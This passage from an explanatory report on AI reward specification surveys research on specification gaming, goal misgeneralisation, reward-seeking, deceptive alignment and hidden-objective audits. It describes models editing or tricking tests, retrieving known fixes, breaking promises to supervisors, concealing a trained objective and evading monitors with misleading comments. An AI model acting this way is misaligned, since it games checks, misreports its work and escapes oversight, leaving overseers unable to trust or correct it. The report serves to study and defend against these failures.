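*P* is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward as in the person's ranking, and *Q* is the number that have the opposite order. *X* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

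Suppose the owner ranks five plans as follows.

| Plan | Owner's rank | Gigabytes freed | Score with a penalty of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A and B | 1 | 200 | 164 |
| Delete A | 2 | 120 | 114 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete A and C | 4 | 270 | 84 |
| Delete all four | 5 | 400 | −176 |

Ranking the plans by gigabytes freed puts three of the ten pairs in her order and seven in the opposite order, which gives a coefficient of −0.4. With the penalty, nine pairs agree and one does not, which gives 0.8. In the remaining pair, she would rather do nothing than delete A and C, but the score favours deleting them because the gain from A outweighs the expected harm from C. Any penalty between about 871 and 1,600 matches her whole ranking. An owner who ranks the plans this way has in effect rejected the 10% trade, because even the lowest of these penalties allows a risk of only about 7%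 for 60 GB.

The coefficient applies to a reward and a discount factor together. If the owner prefers asking about the logs to deleting them at once, a discount factor of 0.5 will rank the two options in the wrong order even if the reward is correct.

The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so a mistake about personal archives counts no more than one about build files. The designer should therefore read the pairs that disagree as well as the number. The coefficient also covers only the plans in the sample. If none of them deletes the only copy of a file, a coefficient of 1 is no evidence that the specification handles backups correctly.

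### Comparing two rewards without training

Sometimes a designer has two candidate rewards to compare. Researchers usually evaluate a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can mislead. The agent may behave badly because it was poorly trained, or behave well even though the reward is faulty. For example, a user may prefer state 1 to state 2 and state 2 to state 3, while the learned reward reverses the last two. The agent correctly goes to state 1 until something blocks the way, and then goes to state 3, which the user likes least.

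Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), measures the distance between two rewards directly. It first adjusts each reward to remove the harmless kind of shaping described above:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *U*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *U*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *U*, *S*′)]

*S* and *S*′ are states drawn at random, and *U* is a random action. EPIC then takes a sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over that sample:

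distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A distance of 0 means the rewards are perfectly correlated, and a distance of 1 means they are opposites. For a single decision on the server, the adjustment only subtracts a constant. If the sample contains one deletion of each group, the rewards with penalties of 600 and 450 are only 0.03 apart. They still lead to different plans, because the agent deletes group C only under the lower penalty. Under the higher penalty, deleting group C lowers the reward by 30 GB, so a small distance is reasonable here.

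Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises one reward instead of the other, its loss is at most

16*K* × (typical size of the reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

*K* measures how much more often any particular move occurs under the best policies than in the sample. If *K* is 1,000 and γ is 0.9, a distance of 0.03 allows a loss of 4,800 times the typical reward, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. If no move in the sample deletes an only copy, two rewards that differ only on such deletions can be at a distance of 0, and the theorem does not apply to a policy that makes such deletions.

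EPIC pairs states at random, so it also uses the reward's values for moves that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on moves outside its training data. Gleave and colleagues include these moves deliberately, because a move impossible in training may be possible where people use the system.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) found a different weakness in EPIC, which does not limit the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The paper's own family of measures uses the environment's real transition probabilities and bounds this share from above and below. Under these measures, two rewards are at a distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies identically.

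They tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for one of their measures and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less accurate in a simulated task with continuous movement, where the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9. The estimated distances were still in the expected order, so a designer could use them to rank candidates but not to decide whether one is close enough.

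The designer rarely has the true reward to compare a specification with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several rewards learned by different methods and giving more credence to the largest group that agrees. As with an ensemble of reward models, this works only if the methods make different mistakes.

### Tests that reject good work or accept bad work

Many specifications include a test that returns only pass or fail. For the server, a test might require 200 GB of free space and no complaints for a week. It would fail an agent that stopped at 120 GB because lawyers had ordered staff to preserve the logs, and it would pass one that deleted the archives of somebody who was on holiday and didn't notice that week. A designer can look for both errors by running the test on solutions of known quality before training any agent on it.

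Widely used tests contain both kinds of error. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software without seeing the tests that grade it. Software engineers selected the 500 from 1,699 candidates, and three experts checked each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) nevertheless reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems audited had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

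In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others in the same function.

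The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI audited, which were those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the unaudited problems may contain more. Problems that a capable system repeatedly fails are a good place to look for faulty tests. Passing can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it knew the release notes for the real fix.

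OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 were found to be broken. A separate review by software engineers found 249.

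Some tests had the opposite fault, covering too little and passing incomplete fixes. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. A designer who relies on automated review instead of engineers may therefore miss more tests that accept wrong solutions. These tests are also the more dangerous kind in training, because they reward wrong solutions.

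The Qwen Team require each test they generate to fail on the faulty software and pass on the known fix. This shows that the test can distinguish those two versions, but not how it treats other correct fixes. They therefore built an AI judge to check whether the tests match the instructions and whether the instructions are clear, and compared its judgments with human labels. The version that was best at finding mismatches had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, of 81 out of 100 for mismatches and 91 for clarity. When they removed the tasks that the judge flagged as faulty, a model trained on the rest did better on two of three coding benchmarks and about the same on the third.

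If the grader is a model that applies written rules, the designer should also test whether different readers agree on what the rules mean.

### Features that a reward favours by accident

A reward with no obvious fault can still favour a feature that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced much of the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

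To find the cause, OpenAI compared the rewards for model outputs on the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a neutral reward would do so in about half.

A designer could run the same comparison on sample outputs before training, without knowing which words to suspect. A program could list the words, formatting habits and lengths that vary between answers to the same task, then check which correlate with higher scores. With 10,000 features and a 5% significance level, about 500 would look favoured by chance, so the designer should look for features that raise scores across many separate datasets. For the server, the list might include the length of the agent's report or the word "temporary" in a folder's name.

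A feature can be linked to a higher score for a good reason. For example, an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful, which the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage. The designer can check by removing the word, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring the answer again. If the score falls, the grader is rewarding the word itself. This method cannot find a feature that no sample output contains, such as a trick that an agent discovers only during training.

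Checking a reward only in the setting where it applies would also underestimate its effects. OpenAI gave the reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without them. OpenAI believes that later training can spread such habits, for instance when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples.

### Why passing is not proof

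All these checks use a limited sample of behaviour, and training moves the agent away from that sample. Skalse and colleagues point out that low error on test data shows a learned reward is accurate on similar data, but optimising the reward produces different behaviour.

Suppose the server's designer learns a reward from past clean-ups, of which only 1% deleted the personal archives in group D. The learned reward is exact except that it omits the expected loss from deleting the archives, so it values the deletion at 50 GB instead of −310 GB. Its average error on the past clean-ups is only 3.6 GB (1% of 360 GB). But an agent trained on this reward deletes the archives every time. The reward's average error is then 360 GB, and each clean-up loses 310 GB of value through that deletion alone. More data of the same kind would change neither the average error nor the agent's behaviour if the model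 kept making this mistake.

The Qwen Team go further and argue that no fixed reward can stay effective as coding agents improve. They call this the verification horizon, because a perfect check recedes as the agents get stronger. In their account, a good check has to be cheap enough to run at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, and each common method lacks one of these:

- Automated tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but cover only a small part of what the user wants.
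- AI judges are cheap and can assess more of it, but a stronger model learns to exploit them.
- Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but too expensive for training.

Their evidence includes a coding model trained on tests they had already hardened against known tricks, for example by removing later changes from the software's history and disabling internet access where a task did not need it. The model still looked for a copy of the solution in 4.3% of runs. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the tests were still rewarding the search.

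The team then added a monitor that reviewed the agent's commands and penalised suspicious ones, and they updated the monitor's list of tricks throughout training. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. In the run without a monitor, the overall pass rate could stay high while the share of honest passes fell sharply late in training, so a designer who checked only the pass rate would have missed the drop.

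These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the same monitor was used to train the model and to count the cheating. Any trick missing from the monitor's list would count as a legitimate pass. Independent benchmarks for gaming are a better test of the result. The general claim is also too strong for tasks with an exact definition of success. A formal proof checker, for example, does not become less reliable when the system writing the proofs improves, though it cannot check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted.

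## What training makes the system pursue

A system trained on a specification that passes every check can still pursue a goal other than the one specified. Training keeps behaviour that scored well, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks.

Suppose the server's designer uses a sound reward, the gigabytes freed minus 600 for each needed group destroyed. On every training server the best plan is to delete groups A and B, and the agent learns to do this. At least three rules would produce that behaviour. The table gives the groups an agent would delete under each rule, with the plan's true expected value in brackets.

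| Learned rule | Training servers | Experiment results sit in a folder called "run logs" | A faulty grader counts only free space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a group if the space is worth the risk | A and B (164) | A and B (164) | A and B (164) |
| Delete folders with "build" or "log" in the name | A and B (164) | A, B and C (134) | A and B (164) |
| Delete whatever the grader scores highest | A and B (164) | A and B (164) | All four (−176) |

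All three rules earn 164 in training, so the reward does not favour the one the designer intended. Inverse reward design would keep several candidates and plan cautiously, but ordinary training produces a single policy, and possibly nobody knows which rule it follows.

### A goal that nobody wrote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) sets out the general argument. A training algorithm searches for a network whose outputs score well. Since planning helps with many tasks, the search may find a learned optimiser, a network that selects plans according to a goal. The designers wrote the score but not this goal, which only has to yield high-scoring plans on the training tasks. On different tasks the system still follows its own goal, and it may do so very competently.

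"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks red things scores just as well there as one that seeks doors. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent that seeks red things goes to those objects instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the designers' intention and the training score the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the training score and the learned optimiser's goal the inner alignment problem. Penalties, inferred rewards and learned constraints all address the outer problem. The inner problem is hardest to detect in what they call deceptive alignment, where the learned optimiser has an accurate model of the training score but pursues it only as a means to some other goal.

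### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a mismatch of this kind in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

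The coin often lies in the agent's path, so a raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoids monsters and lava, not because it seeks the coin.

Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues made training more varied by placing it at random in just 2% of levels. An agent that ignored the coin would still hit it in roughly half of those levels, so it would lose only about 1% of the available reward, but that was apparently enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level also worked.

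Other games needed more variety in training. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had not distinguished colour from shape. To prevent this, a designer has to think of the distinction before training and include cases that test it. On the server, someone would have to anticipate that a folder named "run logs" might contain experiment results.

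### Whether the network has a goal at all

The CoinRun agent may only have a habit of moving right, without representing the end of the level as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a learned system need not optimise anything, and compare such a system to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it. They define an optimiser by its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is one. They also say the conditions under which training produces optimisers are very poorly understood.

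For some failures, it hardly matters whether the agent has a habit or a goal. An agent with a habit of deleting folders named "log" destroys the same experiment results as an agent whose goal is to remove logs. The two differ when they meet an obstacle. If the folder is write-protected, the agent with the habit will probably fail, whereas the agent with the goal might look for a way to change the permissions.

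Langosco and colleagues avoid the question by defining goal misgeneralisation through behaviour. They compare how probable a system's behaviour in a new setting would be if it were pursuing some reward and if it were an unoptimised policy. If the behaviour is more probable in the first case but earns little of the intended reward, they count it as goal misgeneralisation.

*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* raises a different objection to the framework. A training score ranks whole networks, but a learned goal ranks the plans that one network considers, so it is unclear what it would mean for the two to agree. One commenter replies that a training score is usually an average of scores on individual tasks. When it is, one can compare the plans' scores on a given task with the network's own ranking of them. This answers the objection for the server, where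 the designer can say what each clean-up is worth. But the average covers only the training tasks, and all three rules in the table agree on those.

### Siding with the grader

An agent that does whatever the grader scores highest is hard to catch, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI measured this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in a study published in July 2026. Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking, because a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing its grader.

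Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the grader's wishes from everyone else's by changing what the model had learned about them. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. They then measured

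grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a style may infer that users like it too. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

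The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs, for three coding styles. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader, and changed much less in the other pairings. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

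Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing tasks, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high with the first set of documents as with the second late in training, and about twice as high early on.

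The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The rate changed a lot when the model learned that the grader rewards honesty, which is consistent with the model already expecting graders to reward finished tasks.

These results do not show that the o3 model OpenAI released behaves this way, because the researchers tested only checkpoints without safety training. They studied one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. They also compared only the parties they had chosen, so something else, such as OpenAI's published specification, might influence the model more than the grader does. The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal.

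Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party. The method correctly identified the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. But on three of four tests, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. If an unfamiliar model showed a small lean towards the grader, nobody would know whether it was real. The rise over o3's training is better evidence than any single gap, because flaws in the documents would affect every checkpoint.

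They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with tests the models could edit. After this training, the average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than editing tests.

### How gaming spreads, and permission as a remedy

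Training on one kind of bad behaviour can produce others. Research found that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that emergent misalignment can also arise in realistic training, when models learn to game coding environments. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic then gave these models standard safety training on chat-style prompts. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

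Telling the model during training that gaming was allowed worked better. This technique, inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models. It probably works because a model that games a task against its instructions learns that breaking instructions is rewarded, whereas a model with permission to game is still following its instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that permission interrupts an association, learned from ordinary text, between gaming and being misaligned in general.

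Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt permitting bad behaviour during training can later trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later put the same prompt before unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under similar or opposite prompts, but this benefit did not appear in every model they tried.

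Some triggers were hard to predict. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, paired with a distinctive formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when that formatting appeared. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly stopped this. But when the researchers used the same prompt in testing, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had this effect, though results varied widely between training runs.

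These experiments used small-scale training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs and reasoned before answering, and both seem to help. When Dubiński and colleagues added written reasoning to DeepSeek-V3.1's training data, misaligned answers under the original prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Removing the reasoning but keeping its formatting gave 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the drop. Anthropic's tests also did not repeat the training prompt, so they would not have exposed this kind of trigger.

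Replacing the permission with an invented word does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used such a word to mark the setting where bad behaviour belonged. Misbehaviour still appeared under prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the invented word with an English synonym, again with wide variation. Similarly, training the server agent with a prompt such as "this is a test server, so use any method" could lead it to misbehave when an administrator mentions a test server in real use.

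### Comparing permission with penalties

Inoculation is meant to stop gaming from spreading, but a designer may also want to stop the gaming itself. *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, compared several ways to do this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model earned reward for solving programming problems, but it could also earn the reward by writing its own version of the function that checked its answers. It gamed 0.09% of problems before training and about 79% afterwards.

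The researchers compared three interventions, with three training runs for each setting:

- **Penalty:** a monitor flags gaming and the program subtracts an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer.
- **Screening:** the program leaves flagged answers out of training.
- **Inoculation:** the training prompt encourages or permits gaming, and the researchers remove it for testing.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept gaming at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with these methods also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening allowed slightly more gaming because it left in correct answers that also replaced the checking function. These answers still earned reward, so the behaviour became more common.

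Inoculation gave partial protection at best. Gaming in testing ranged from rare in some runs to almost constant in others, and the prompt that protected best reduced coding ability the most. The study did not measure wider misbehaviour, so it does not contradict Anthropic's result.

A penalty for detected cheating has to be large enough to make up for the attempts the monitor misses, but a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags honest work. Under both the penalty and screening, less accurate monitors were associated with lower coding ability in the trained model.

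A monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict whether the model would learn to game. A probe that read the model's internal activity was only 80% accurate, but a penalty based on it eliminated gaming. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the model learned to game in one run in three. With so few runs, chance could explain much of this difference. In some runs where the model learned to game, it also wrote longer answers or added misleading comments to its code, which may have helped it evade the monitor.

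### Searching a trained model for a hidden objective

If training can produce a goal that the designer did not write, somebody has to examine the trained system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such a goal when the researchers already knew what it was.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes an experiment in which researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new errors that it read about only during testing. The researchers concluded that it had learned to do whatever it had read would earn high scores from reward models. They also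 trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself and list more than 90% of the errors the model exploited.

| Team | Access | Time to the key discovery | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
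| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 14 hours, without success | Over 70 | No |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into features a person can inspect. Teams 1 and 2 used one to find a feature linked to errors in reward models, which led them to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's private notes, let the model continue, and noticed mentions of reward models and a study of their errors. The team could then search the training data for those terms.

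Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Unlike the other teams, it could not check the data, so it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit directly. It could still have succeeded in principle, because the model would describe the errors in detail to anyone who asked about the invented study by name. Outside auditors who can only talk to a model are in a similar position.

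The test was easier than a real audit in that the invented documents, about 450 among 4.5 million, stated the key facts outright. A goal that training builds up from many small influences would leave no such documents to find. The test was harder in another respect, because a real developer would not normally train a model to hide its objective. The teams differed in size and experience, so their times are weak evidence of which tools work best.

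Correcting the reward would probably not have repaired this model. A designer who fixed all 47 rewarded errors would have had a better specification for the next training run, but the existing model would still have exploited the other five. On the server, if the designer fixed a grader that counts only free space, the agent would still look for another fault in the grader. The designer would have to test the agent on cases where the grader's scores conflict with what the administrators want.

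## How often current systems exploit their specifications

A designer who can't inspect a model's goals can still count how often it games its tasks. This is difficult because gaming, incompetence and unclear instructions can all produce the same bad result. Suppose an agent clears space on a server until it passes a script's check for 200 GB free, and the next day the owners find that their experiment results are gone. The agent may have deleted them because the script counts only free space, which is gaming. It may have tried to work out which files people needed and got it wrong, which is incompetence. Or the designer may have written "clear out anything old", and the agent may have interpreted that unclear request reasonably.

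### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates exploitation from incompetence by using programming tasks on which an agent that follows its instructions scores zero. The researchers took programming problems that come with tests and had a language model alter the tests until they contradicted the written task. In one version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. In the other, the tests require two different answers for the same input. The instructions told the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes every test has therefore almost certainly broken its instructions, while an agent that is only bad at programming fails.

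The equivalent test on the server would let the agent delete only build files, which take up 120 GB, while the script would require 200 GB to be freed. An agent that passes has freed the other 80 GB by deleting files it wasn't allowed to delete.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that neither the real fix nor the original program passed the altered tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also altered 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm problems, but had no standard solutions to check them against.

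GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9%. Part of the difference is probably that the agent had no tools on LiveCodeBench, so it could not edit the tests. Most models cheated more on these problems when they had tools.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as counting a test's calls to a function and changing the answer on the second call. In one run, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.

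Looser instructions led to much more cheating on the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only asked them to implement the function and leave the tests alone. With the instruction to stop and explain, GPT-5's rate was 1% and o3's was 33%. The same change had less effect on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person helped more there. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate hardly changed.

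This design counts only successful cheating, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. An agent counted as cheating may also believe it is doing what the user wants. Claude Opus 4.1 once kept a database setting it had been instructed to replace, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. An agent that repairs a wrong test and reports the repair has still broken its instructions, but it has not misled anybody.

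### Flawed scores and missing constraints

Every task in ImpossibleBench has a faulty score. Systems can also game a specification because it lacks a constraint, and Dharna and colleagues treat this separately from faulty scores in their August 2026 collection of 26 cases.

The standard example of a faulty score is an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and described in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress round it. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It broke no rules, but the points did not measure progress in the race, so the remedy was to change the scoring.

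*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the company Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over one weekend to about 64%, which would have put it above much larger models. Its other benchmark results showed no such jump. The copies of the software it worked on still contained the project's later history, and the model had learned to search that history for the real fix. Passing the tests was a sensible thing to reward, but nothing kept the model away from the answers. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety removes the history and blocks GitHub, which hosts much of this code, before running the same benchmark. The paper warns that more capable models may find other routes to the answers.

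Such barriers can lower the scores of finished models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study for Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. When Jain removed the repository history and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

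Retrieval accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, yet the model lost only 14 when it could no longer look anything up. So it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those problems itself. Whether the lookups count as gaming depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants a bug fixed may be glad that the agent found an existing fix, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. The lookups become a problem when people read the score as a measure of programming skill. (Cursor has an interest here, since it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative.)

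The broken tasks that OpenAI found in this benchmark also inflate its scores. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

### Eight settings, five of them outside coding

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built a more varied set of tests. They count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores well under the evaluation.

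| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a rating page more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
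| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer after learning that the grader favours it |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a harmful action that earns a high reward |

The customer service and email settings use a comparison to separate gaming from carelessness, because an agent that forgets the link will forget it with friendly customers too. But negative differences count as zero, which biases the result upwards. If an agent forgot the link 10% of the time with everyone, and had 100 conversations of each kind, chance alone would produce an average gaming rate of about 1.7%.

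The multiple-choice settings are easier to dispute, because a model that learns which wrong answer the grader favours might take this as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some settings may be ambiguous, but reply that in most of them at least one model rarely gamed. This shows that honest behaviour is possible, but not that every model understood the task in the same way.

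Every leading model tested gamed its specification some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. The tests also included o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers have since released successors to all six models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

The more lasting result is that models gamed more after reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models, where the second model in each pair was the first after this training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other reasoning models' answers. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

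Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the data entry task to have a chance to invent an answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't say whether the models learned to game because training rewarded it, or whether reasoning training has this effect even when the rewards are sound.

More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable effort gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning turned off as at any other level.

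Two changes to the prompt partly reduced gaming. In the three settings where the task was impossible, telling the agent that it could skip the task or give up cut gaming sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on the others or slightly increased their gaming. In data entry, it brought every model's gaming rate below 3% except Grok 4's, which was 7%. It worked less well on the programming problems.

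Explicitly forbidding the exact trick reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Invalid sales almost disappeared, while gaming on the programming problems again changed less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in real use because designers seldom know every trick in advance.

### Planted shortcuts and current agents

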